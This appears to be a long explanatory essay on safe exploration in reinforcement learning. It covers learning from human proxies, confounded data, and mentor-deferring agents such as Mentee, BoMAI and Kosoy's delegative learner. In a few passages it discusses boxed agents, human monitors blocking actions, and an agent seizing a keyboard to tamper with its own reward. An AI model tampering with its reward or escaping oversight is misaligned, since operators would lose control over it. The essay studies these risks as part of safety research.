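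Both remedies have drawbacks for safe exploration. One gives the learner some experience of its own, which it was supposed to avoid, and in a world with traps even 6% may be too much. The other requires broad data, so proxies have to try unusual things, which moves the danger to them. A proxy who never goes near the edge of a cliff stays safe, but then the learner finds out nothing about the edge.

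More data of the same kind may not help with long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested standard offline methods with up to a billion recorded steps and found that they often stopped improving on tasks requiring long chains of decisions. Performance improved when the researchers shortened the chain over which the learner had to plan and estimate values. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the chain can discard the information needed to identify the best policy.

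### Practising in a learned model

Human proxies can supply broader data if asked. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) asked for such data using ReQueST, a method that earlier researchers had tried only in simple two-dimensional settings. The task was to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, in a three-dimensional arena. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

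Twenty contractors spent eight hours each moving around the arena, 160 person-hours in all, and produced about 15,000 recordings. The researchers instructed them to explore as thoroughly as possible without falling, and to collect apples only some of the time. The researchers used these recordings to train a world model that generated video of what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. Contractors then watched generated clips and drew a curve for each, rating every moment from −1 to 1. They rated approaching an apple highly and getting close to the edge negatively. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings, then used it to generate new clips that it scored extremely high or low, which exposed its mistakes. They collected ratings for those clips too. The ratings took another 10 person-hours.

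The finished agent acted in the actual arena by planning. It generated 128 random sequences of 100 actions, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out its first 50 actions, and planned again.

This method involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learner, and all of the method's falls were contractors' mistakes. The standard learner eventually collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent collected two on average. But even in the best case, the standard learner fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the process after removing every recording that contained an unsafe state, and safety did not change significantly. The agent could therefore learn to avoid falling from data that contained no falls, because people had told it that being near the edge was bad.

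Learning about danger from other people's actions requires a visible region near the danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where opening the grippers makes a safe state unsafe almost at once. People must also be able to recognise danger, and enough of them must be able to do the task safely, which rules out helicopter aerobatics.

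The world model was the weakest part. Apples appeared and disappeared in its predictions, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. It was too unreliable for the researchers to use it to confirm that an agent was safe before releasing the agent. They chose some of the reward model's settings by checking how well the resulting agents did in the actual arena, which they admit would not be possible in a real-world application.

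World models have since improved considerably. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft purely from recorded play. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the video, then learns to imitate the recorded players, and finally improves its policy by practising inside its own model. Each practice sequence starts from a recorded situation, and a penalty discourages the policy from straying far from the imitation it started with.

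Dreamer 4 shows that a passive learner can master a long task, which the tandem experiments might have given reason to doubt. This result is consistent with the conjecture by Ostrovski and colleagues, because the penalty is the kind of restraint they said was missing. The contrast with the maze experiment is harder to interpret, since Dreamer 4 differs from the older program in its model, data and penalty. Minecraft characters also come back to life after dying, so a policy that usually works there may still be too dangerous for a real machine.

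Other recent projects learn from existing video. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the V-JEPA 2 model trained on over a million hours of internet video. Most video does not record the commands behind the movements it shows, so the developers added a small amount of robot data that does. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that 62 hours of this data were enough for the model to plan movements for a real robot arm, which picked up and moved objects in a place that was not in its training data. DreamDojo, described in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), learns from video people recorded from their own point of view and infers numerical stand-ins for the missing actions. After adapting the model to a particular robot, its developers use it to compare policies and select actions by simulation.

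These projects reduce how much anyone has to risk for the learner's benefit. People who film themselves cooking would have cooked anyway, so training on their videos causes no additional accidents. But people mostly film themselves doing things they already know how to do, and the camera does not capture everything they know.

### Confounding, and a car on an icy road

Suppose a learner studies the record of a careful driver, who serves as the proxy. The road is icy on 20% of days. On an icy day, the car crashes with probability 50% if the driver doesn't brake and 20% if she does. On a dry day, the probability is 1% either way. The driver brakes only on ice. The record shows whether she braked and whether she crashed, but not whether there was ice.

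| Over 1,000 days | Days | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver braked (all icy days) | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| The driver did not brake (all dry days) | 800 | 8 | 1% |

Braking seems to make a crash twenty times as likely. A learner that believed this would never brake and would crash on 10.8% of days (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%). Always braking would reduce that to 4.8% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%).

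Ice is a *confounder* because it influences both the action and the result, and an *unmeasured* one because the record omits it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general situation, in which the agent that produced the data may have seen something the learner cannot. Hibbard's learner would have the same difficulty if its surrogates noticed things it did not record.

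A longer record doesn't help, because a million days would give the same crash rates of 20% and 1%. The pessimism described above fails too, because both actions have hundreds of examples, so their margins are small. Even imitation fails if the learner cannot detect ice. It could copy how often the driver brakes, but it would brake on random days and crash on 9.6% of all days, twice as often as she does.

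No method can solve the problem from this record alone. Consider a second world without ice, where braking causes a crash 20% of the time because the brakes are faulty, the crash rate without braking is 1%, and the driver brakes at random on 20% of days. This world produces an identical record, but here the learner should never brake. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that confounding is a source of error distinct from a shortage of data. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) identify conditions under which no method can reliably estimate a policy's value, however much data it has. For these cases, they offer lower bounds on the value.

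Bounds can be too loose to help. In the braking case, the record doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had not braked on the 200 days she did, or had braked on the other 800. With no further assumptions, the crash rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8% for never braking, and from 4% to 84% for always braking. A learner that compared the worst cases would still choose never to brake. The record establishes the crash rate only for the driver's own policy, 4.8%, which is a reason to let her keep driving.

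If the record showed when the road was icy, the data would no longer be confounded, but they would have a gap in coverage. The driver always braked on ice and never on dry roads, so the learner would have no examples of the alternatives. A pessimistic learner that could detect ice would then do what the driver does, which works well here.

The driver could also settle the question by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to brake. Her choice would then have nothing to do with the ice, and the record would show the true crash rates of 4.8% and 10.8%. But over 1,000 days she would have about 78 crashes instead of 48. A safer option is to find an *instrumental variable*, which changes how often the proxy takes an action but affects the result in no other way. Randomly timed reminders to brake might work, if they did not also make her drive more slowly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with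 Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) combines this idea with pessimism to handle both confounding and poor coverage.

Robots can have the same problem when the learner observes less than the agent that chose the actions. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent that produced the data could observe all 11 measurements of the robot's state, but the learner could not observe the angle of the thigh joint. Standard methods did poorly, and conservative Q-learning did not correct the error.

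### Learning to experiment from a record

A record of experiments is more informative than a record of routine behaviour. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a passive learner could learn how to experiment.

In one experiment, researchers built small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influenced others, with a new pattern of influences each time. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to observe the effects, then used what it had found to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learner imitated recordings of the expert. In all the training systems, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The learner then acted in new systems where E depended most strongly on a path through D. It experimented, discovered the new connection, and achieved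 close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules based on correlations.

In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered at a time, the learner also experimented correctly on combinations that it had never seen anyone test. Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the learner could not tell from the rewards which feature counted. Learners trained to predict explanations such as "this object is uniquely square" later chose by the feature named in the explanations. In a text version of a related task, a language model with 70 billion parameters solved new cases after four worked examples, but only when these included explanations or reasoning.

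Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper remain experimental data when somebody else reads them. The expert's choice of which variable to change did not depend on hidden conditions, unlike the driver's choice to brake. They do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that confounding is no longer a problem. Their systems were small, and the learner had unlimited demonstrations.

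The learner learned from the record how to find things out, but it had to run its own experiments to discover the new connection. Those experiments were all harmless, but changing every variable once to see what happens is a poor strategy in the two-door hall.

### From demonstrations to the learner's own trials

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a teacher's demonstrations can replace deliberate exploration. They were working on autonomous helicopters. The best algorithms of the time were unsuitable because they would have steered the helicopter towards every unexplored part of the environment, including those where it would crash.

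In one method, a teacher performs the task several times, and the learner builds a model of the environment from the recordings. The learner computes the best policy according to the model and tries it on the real system, without taking any actions purely to explore. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, training ends. Otherwise, the learner adds the data from the failed attempt to its record, improves the model, and tries again.

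Let U(π) be the average total reward of policy π in one trial, and let π_T be the teacher's policy. For any tolerance α and any small failure probability δ, the final policy satisfies

U(π) ≥ U(π_T) − α

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the teacher gives enough demonstrations and the learner tests each policy often enough. The required numbers grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

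Enough demonstrations make the model accurate about the teacher's policy. The learner could have chosen that policy, so any policy it chooses instead must look at least as good in the model. If that policy does clearly worse than the teacher's in reality, the model must have been wrong about some of the states and actions the learner encountered. The failed attempt supplies data on these, and a limited number of visits is enough to correct each error, so the learner can fail this way only a limited number of times. The passive learners in the later experiments lacked this correction.

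The theorem has demanding conditions. The learner must know the reward function and observe the full state, so the theorem does not cover hazards like hidden ice. The environment must either have finitely many states and actions or follow equations that are linear in known features. Each trial lasts a fixed number of steps, and then the system resets. The teacher does not have to be good, but the theorem guarantees performance only relative to the teacher's. For 10 states, 2 actions, trials of 10 steps, rewards of up to 1 per step, α = 1 and δ = 0.1, the number of demonstrations that the proof shows to be sufficient is about 16 trillion. Practical systems need far fewer, but the proof does not guarantee their performance with so few.

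The learner also acts for itself every time it tests a policy. The theorem limits how many tests can fail but not how much damage a failure does, and starting afresh after each trial assumes that someone can repair or replace whatever broke. Abbeel and Ng argue only that a policy trying to do the task well tends to be gentler than one that seeks out the unknown. Their own experience supports this. None of the dozens of policies they had tried on the helicopter deliberately jerked it back and forth, and their first crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the aircraft's limits, pushed the control sticks to their extremes until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

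## How can a learner judge when to let a mentor act?

Abbeel and Ng's learner tests its own policies, so it makes its own mistakes. It could avoid some by letting a mentor take over at the right moments, but it would have to recognise those moments. Clouse's learner asked for help when its estimates for the available actions were close together, which is misleading in mazes. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and several co-authors have since developed rules, with proofs, for when to ask. Their learners assign weights to a list of hypotheses about the world and do not assume that errors can be repaired.

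### An agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) first examines what happens when a learner explores on its own. The environment can be any *computable* one, meaning that a computer program could calculate its probabilities. It may depend on the whole history instead of just the present state, it never restarts, and it may contain traps.

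The *value* V of a policy is the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best possible value and its own shrinks to zero with probability 1:

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

Here h is the history so far, π is the agent's policy, and V* is the best value any policy could achieve from that point. This is a weaker goal than no-regret learning, because the agent only has to do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, even if that is a trap.

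Even this goal is dangerous. The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. Then, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or permanently lose the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will be either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated".

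The proof rests on a lemma that the agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose an agent has opened a valve ten times and never opens it again, despite endless opportunities. A second environment could be identical except that the eleventh opening brings maximum reward forever. This environment is computable too, so an asymptotically optimal agent must also approach the best value there. But the agent never opens the valve an eleventh time, so it observes the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, opening the valve is always worth 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 because there is no heaven on the path it follows. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the assumption. It must therefore open the valve again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. It also applies to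 any computable plan of any length, as long as the situation in which the plan begins keeps recurring.

One of those plans may destroy the agent. If each attempt has just a 1% chance of doing so, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and it will eventually be destroyed unless the opportunities stop. For an advanced agent in the real world, losing every opportunity to destroy itself would mean losing many other abilities. Cohen and colleagues point out that staff at psychiatric hospitals know a patient can do serious harm with a pen.

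One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something wonderful.

The theorem is about unlimited time, and it gives no date by which the agent will come to harm. It does apply to real designs. Cohen and colleagues discuss three existing agents that are asymptotically optimal, one of them from Cohen's own earlier work, and all three try everything even in environments that do contain a heaven. (Two of them reach the optimum only on average over time, for which the theorem is slightly weaker.)

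An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, weights all computable environments by their probability and maximises expected reward, so it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Suppose it has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to "forever" and ¼ to "1 from the very start", and each reward counts for 0.9 times the one before. Trying action 1 once at the start is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent instead tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that this action will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent sensibly gives up, though it may be missing a reward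 of 1 at every later step.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues then propose Mentee, an agent that leaves the exploring to a mentor. Mentee keeps two sets of weighted hypotheses, one about the environment and one about the mentor's policy. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward, averaged over all its hypotheses about the environment. When it defers, the mentor chooses the action, and Mentee updates both sets.

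Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more. It measures learning by *information gain*, the amount by which new evidence changes its weights:

IG = Σ w_new · log(w_new / w_old)

The sum runs over every pairing of an environment with a mentor policy. If two hypotheses start with equal weights and an observation shows which is true, the gain is 1 bit. If the learner is already 90% sure of one of them, it expects to gain only 0.47 bits from that observation, because it will probably confirm what it already believes.

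Some facts come to light only after several steps in a row, for example at the end of a long corridor. A learner that decided afresh at every step might take back control halfway along. Mentee's probability of deferring is therefore

p = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · V(m, k)}

Here m is the length of a possible period of mentoring, from 1 step upwards, and k runs from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, so a promising period that began k steps ago continues to raise the probability p until its m steps are over. The constant η sets how readily Mentee defers. Each m contributes m terms, each with a factor of 1/(m²(m + 1)). These factors add up to 1 over all m, so p never exceeds 1.

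Two results follow if the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses and Mentee places little weight on the very distant future. First, the probability of deferring shrinks to zero. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept deferring with a probability above some fixed level, it would gain an infinite amount. Second, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's in the long run. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would achieve, and it would switch if its own policy did worse.

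The second result compares the two from Mentee's current position, so it still holds if Mentee has fallen into a trap. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe. Mentee may still generalise badly and destroy itself while doing what it thinks is best.

Mentee's test environment was a grid of 10 by 10 cells containing walls, traps and reward dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step, while a trap gave −30 at every step forever. Traps and dispensers were equally common. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

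The other three agents had no mentor, so the experiment is better evidence that a mentor helps than that this rule for asking is good. A fairer test of the rule would give the same mentor to an agent that asked at random on 6.7% of steps. The mentor was also perfectly reliable about traps, which few human mentors would be.

Designers could instead ask a human to watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree this is better when the human can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a person watching would not see what was wrong with them. A mentor still protects against these sequences, because a person would not carry them out either.

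### BoMAI

An earlier design from the same line of research lets a human take over for longer. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which works in a sealed room and tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much information it would expect to gain if a human mentor chose every action in that episode. The human takes the episode with probability

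p = min{1, η · IG}

With η = 0.1, the human always acts in an episode whose expected information gain is 10 bits or more, and has a 10% chance of acting in one whose expected gain is 1 bit.

The finite-information argument again limits how often this happens. If pᵢ is the probability that the human takes episode i, then the expected value of the sum p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + … is finite, which means, roughly, that pᵢ shrinks faster than 1/√i. The human can still go on taking episodes forever, at a falling rate. For example, pᵢ = i^(−0.6) satisfies the condition, and the human would then take about 100 of the first 10,000 episodes. People could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's performance, but they would then lose the guarantee of further improvement.

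The limit on the sum can also be very large. It is η times the learner's initial uncertainty, divided by the product of the learner's initial weights on the true environment and on the mentor's true policy. With η = 0.1, an uncertainty of 100 bits and initial weights of 1 in 1,000 each, the limit is 10 million, so the theorem would still hold if the human acted in all of the first 10 million episodes.

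BoMAI uses a human to explore, which has advantages over random trials. Random trials cannot avoid traps and may fail to find what matters. Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that a learner that takes a random action with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about events that are visible only at very rare moments. Deliberately seeking information solves that problem, but a curious enough agent eventually tries everything, with the results described above.

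The strength of the guarantee also depends on who explores. BoMAI comes to predict the results of the explorer's policy accurately and then chooses something that looks at least as good, so in the long run it collects at least as much reward as the explorer would. The theorem therefore guarantees human-level performance if the explorer is human, but only the performance of random behaviour if the explorer acts at random. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do much better than human level, because they doubt that anyone learns everything they could from what they observe, but they have not proved this.

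### A learner that expects the worst

Information gain measures how much there is to learn, but not how much harm a mistake would do. In the two-door hall, a learner that has no idea which door leads to the reward would gain 1 bit by watching the mentor. Under BoMAI's formula with η = 0.1, it would let the mentor choose with a probability of only 10%. Otherwise it would pick a door itself and be wrong half the time, so its overall chance of getting stuck in the bad room would be 45%. A larger η would lower this risk, but the learner would also ask more often about trivial matters.

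Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, base the decision on the worst plausible outcome. Their learner lists its models of the world from most to least probable, stopping once their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It judges each policy by its lowest value under any listed model, then selects the policy with the highest worst-case value.

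Suppose the learner has three models, and that taking a certain action is its only alternative to deferring.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Value of the action | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Value of the mentor's policy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

BoMAI plans with the single most probable model, so it would value the action at 0.9. Mentee would average all three and get 0.83. Both would therefore take the action whenever they were not exploring, despite a 5% chance that it leads to disaster. The pessimistic learner's estimate depends on β. If β is 90%, the list needs only the first two models, since their combined weight is 95%, and the worst-case value is 0.8. If β is 97%, the list must also include the third model, and the worst-case value falls to 0.

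To decide whether to ask, the learner compares three numbers. Y is the best worst-case value that it can achieve. X is the value of the mentor's policy according to one model of the world and one model of the mentor, which the learner draws at random in proportion to their weights. Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly from between 0 and 2. The learner defers if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

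At β = 90%, X is 0.6 and Y is 0.8, so the learner acts regardless of Z. At β = 97%, Y is 0, so it always defers.

The second condition matters more than it may seem. If the third model valued the action at 0.1 instead of 0, the learner with β = 97% would compare 0.6 with 0.1 + Z. It would defer if Z was below 0.5, which has a probability of 25%, and otherwise take the action. If it compared 0.6 with 0.1 directly, it would defer every time.

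Z is included for the long-run proofs. It is sometimes very small, so if the mentor's policy continues to look even slightly better, the learner keeps asking occasionally and learns more about that policy. Z is also always positive, so the learner stops asking once the mentor no longer has an advantage. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking shrinks to zero and that the learner's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. They also assume that every reward the learner actually receives is above some positive minimum, which ensures that Y equals 0 only finitely many times.

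This rule solves the two-door problem. Each door has a value of 0 in one of the two possible worlds. If the worlds have equal weights, any β of 50% or more puts both worlds on the list, and the learner defers. If the learner is 90% sure that the left door leads to the reward, it still defers at β = 95%, but at β = 80% it ignores the less likely world and goes left, with a 10% chance of ruin.

### Respecting precedent

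The pessimistic learner also has a safety guarantee that Mentee lacks. Let E be any event that has not yet happened, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. The probability that the learner will ever be the first to cause E, by an action it chooses itself, is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The model μ_E matches the true environment exactly until E happens, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Its initial weight is w(μ_E). While this model is on the learner's list, any policy that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The learner will choose another policy if one has a worst-case value above 0, and will otherwise defer to the mentor.

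The model also tends to stay on the list. Until E happens, it makes the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can lower its weight relative to the true model's. Unlucky observations could lower both weights together, but the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c. This follows from Doob's inequality, a theorem about fair games. If such a fall were more likely, a gambler could profit from a fair game by betting on it.

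Nobody has to describe E to the learner, as they would with a list of forbidden actions, or even know about E in advance. E only has to be detectable by some program of limited complexity, since otherwise μ_E would not be among the learner's hypotheses. The theorem also covers disasters that nobody would notice at first.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If μ_E has an initial weight of 1 in 1,000 and the designers will accept a 1% chance of causing E, then β must be at least 99.999%. A learner that considers every computable world would probably give μ_E a far smaller weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model gains weight before the learner takes over. But this raises the weight of μ_E in the same proportion, so if μ_E began with a thousandth of the true model's weight, it will never have more than a thousandth, however long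 the mentor acts.

The guarantee covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor causes an explosion, it no longer applies to the learner causing a second one. It also covers good events as well as bad. A learner pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of disaster would be equally reluctant to try a new kind of cure, and it could not be relied on to do something unprecedented in an emergency. Extreme caution can also be harmful. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that learners performed worse when they always assumed the worst possible result.

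A pessimistic learner can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of ½. Whatever the value of β, the learner eventually takes the better action more than half the time. For more complicated tasks, Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to notice patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed. A learner with β = 99% could exploit those patterns.

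Cohen and Hutter also argue informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism could discourage a learner from tampering with its own rewards. Suppose one model predicts that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another that it depends on the number typed at a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian learner could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic learner with both models on its list would value this plan no higher than the first model predicts, and that prediction would be low because the operators would not be satisfied.

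### Asking when models of the mentor disagree

A learner can also work without rewards and try only to imitate its mentor. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda study this case in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), where the mentor is called a demonstrator and the environment again never resets. Their learner keeps a set of models of the demonstrator that remain plausible. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action, and it queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

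Suppose two models remain. One predicts that the demonstrator turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, while the other gives 0.5 for each. The learner turns left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining 0.2. If both models gave 0.5 for each turn, it would never ask, even though it could not predict what the demonstrator would do next. The learner asks because its models disagree, so random behavior by the demonstrator does not by itself cause endless queries.

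If the learner keeps the true model among its candidates, it is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout. They also prove that queries quickly become rarer. The learner needs no definition of danger because it imitates a demonstrator who already avoids it. But unlike the pessimistic learner, it has no prospect of doing better than the demonstrator.

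### What a computer can calculate

All of these agents are mathematical ideals. Their proofs require the true environment, or the demonstrator's true policy, to be among the hypotheses. Agents that model the whole world therefore need an enormous set of hypotheses. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternative worlds, and its designers call it "wildly intractable".

The learner cannot calculate the exact weights because that would require adding infinitely many terms. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates them. It checks the models in order of initial weight and stops when the unchecked models can no longer affect which models belong on the list. The learner must then plan by examining every possible future up to a certain length. If each reward counts for 0.99 times the one before and the plan may fall short of the best by up to 0.01, that length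 is 459 steps. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8⁴⁵⁹ possible futures, or about 10⁴¹⁴.

The proofs also give no bound on how long this learning takes. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite bounds for environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction error, and traps make a bound on regret impossible. Plaut and colleagues obtain results for narrower settings by letting the learner transfer knowledge between similar states.

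Researchers have tried some approximations on small problems. For the grid experiment, Cohen, Catt and Hutter limited Mentee's hypotheses to what each cell might contain and which directions the mentor might choose there. Mentee could then treat each cell separately instead of listing all 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentor policies. It planned only six steps ahead, using 1,200 randomly sampled futures. This planning method made Mentee slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

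*Pessimistic Agents*, a public code repository, adapts the pessimistic learner to ordinary reinforcement learning. It replaces the weighted models of the world and the mentor with a distribution over the values that Q-learning estimates, which takes far less computation than simulating whole worlds. The spread of this distribution represents the learner's uncertainty, and a value near its lower end can stand in for the worst case among the plausible models.

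The safety proof depends on a specific model that predicts disaster after an event nobody has ever seen. A spread of values learned from ordinary experience may contain nothing equivalent, so the proof does not automatically apply to a learner that uses one. If every estimate for an untried action happens to be high, the learner has no reason to be pessimistic about it and will not ask the mentor. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations will preserve their results in practice, "or perhaps even in theory", but that remains to be shown.

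## What do the proofs about asking for help guarantee?

Cohen and Hutter put no limit on how long their learner needs to match its mentor. Other researchers have proved limits on both the learner's regret and its number of queries over a given period. A useful proof has to limit both, because a learner can match its mentor exactly by asking at every step, or keep its queries at zero by never asking.

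### Delegative reinforcement learning

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) proves a regret bound for a learner that can hand single decisions to an advisor, and *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a more detailed version. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took the setting from Clouse's work on learners that ask for help. She knew of no other author who had proved a regret bound for it.

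At each step, the learner either takes an ordinary action or delegates by choosing the action ⊥. When it delegates, the advisor chooses an action, which affects the environment as if the learner had taken it. The learner then observes the advisor's choice and the new state. The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions. It never resets and may contain traps. The learner knows how much reward each state gives. It starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true, and considers them equally likely. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities and how the advisor behaves.

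Kosoy calls an advisor "ε-sane" if it never takes an action that lowers the long-run average reward the learner could still achieve, and if in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses each morning between a main road, which gives a reward of 0.5, and a dirt track. Under one hypothesis, the track is a shortcut with a reward of 1, and the advisor takes it on 20% of days. Under the other, the track ends in a bog the robot can never leave, and the advisor never takes it. The advisor is ε-sane under both hypotheses for any ε below 0.2. If the track is a shortcut, a robot that always delegated would earn 0.6 a day on average. Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, which earns 1 a day, so the learner has to do better than its advisor.

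The advisor therefore needs little skill at earning reward, but it must know a great deal about irreversible choices. If one door in the two-door hall led to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to a room with a reward of 0.9, the second room would count as a trap, and an ε-sane advisor could never enter it.

Kosoy's earlier setting, delegative inverse reinforcement learning, had stricter requirements. The advisor had to be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other action, and only the advisor could see the rewards. Regret over n steps grew as n^(2/3) in that setting and grows as n^(3/4) in this one. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 compared with about 31,600.

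### How the learner decides what to delegate

The learner divides time into intervals of m steps. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before taking an action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still holds. If not, the action might lead into a trap, so the learner delegates. After each step, it updates its beliefs using Bayes' theorem and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off η. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that the advisor might take under all the remaining hypotheses, and delegates if there are no such actions.

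When the robot draws the bog hypothesis, it takes the main road without asking, because the advisor sometimes does so under both hypotheses. When it draws the shortcut hypothesis, it would take the track, but it delegates instead. If the advisor takes the track even once, the robot can rule out the bog and use the shortcut every day. If the advisor takes the main road, the robot's belief in the shortcut falls from 50% to 44%. With η = 0.05, the robot discards the shortcut hypothesis after the advisor has chosen the main road 14 times in a row. If the track is a shortcut, the robot has a 4% chance of discarding the correct hypothesis this way.

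Without the cut-off, a single far-fetched hypothesis could keep the learner delegating indefinitely. But with the cut-off, the learner takes calculated risks. In this example the robot can lose only a shortcut, but where the evidence is noisier, bad luck can make a learner discard a correct hypothesis that predicts a trap. The probability that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1).

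### The bound and the horizon

Kosoy's proof starts with an idealised learner that is told which hypothesis is true whenever it is about to discard that hypothesis. This learner delegates only when its hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do, so each delegation should give it information on the order of ηε. Its initial uncertainty is ln N, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times on average, however long it runs. BoMAI's proof uses a similar argument.

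The 2017 version includes exact constants for this step. With 10 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the limit is about 6,060 delegations, and the real learner has at most a 9% chance of discarding the true hypothesis. Lowering η to 0.001 cuts that maximum chance to 0.9% but raises the limit to about 60,600 delegations.

Each reward counts for γ times the one before, so the learner looks ahead roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.9999, for example, H is 10,000. The average regret per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most a constant times

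ηN + τ/m + √(m · ln N / (Hη)) + m · ln N · (1/ε + A) / (Hη²)

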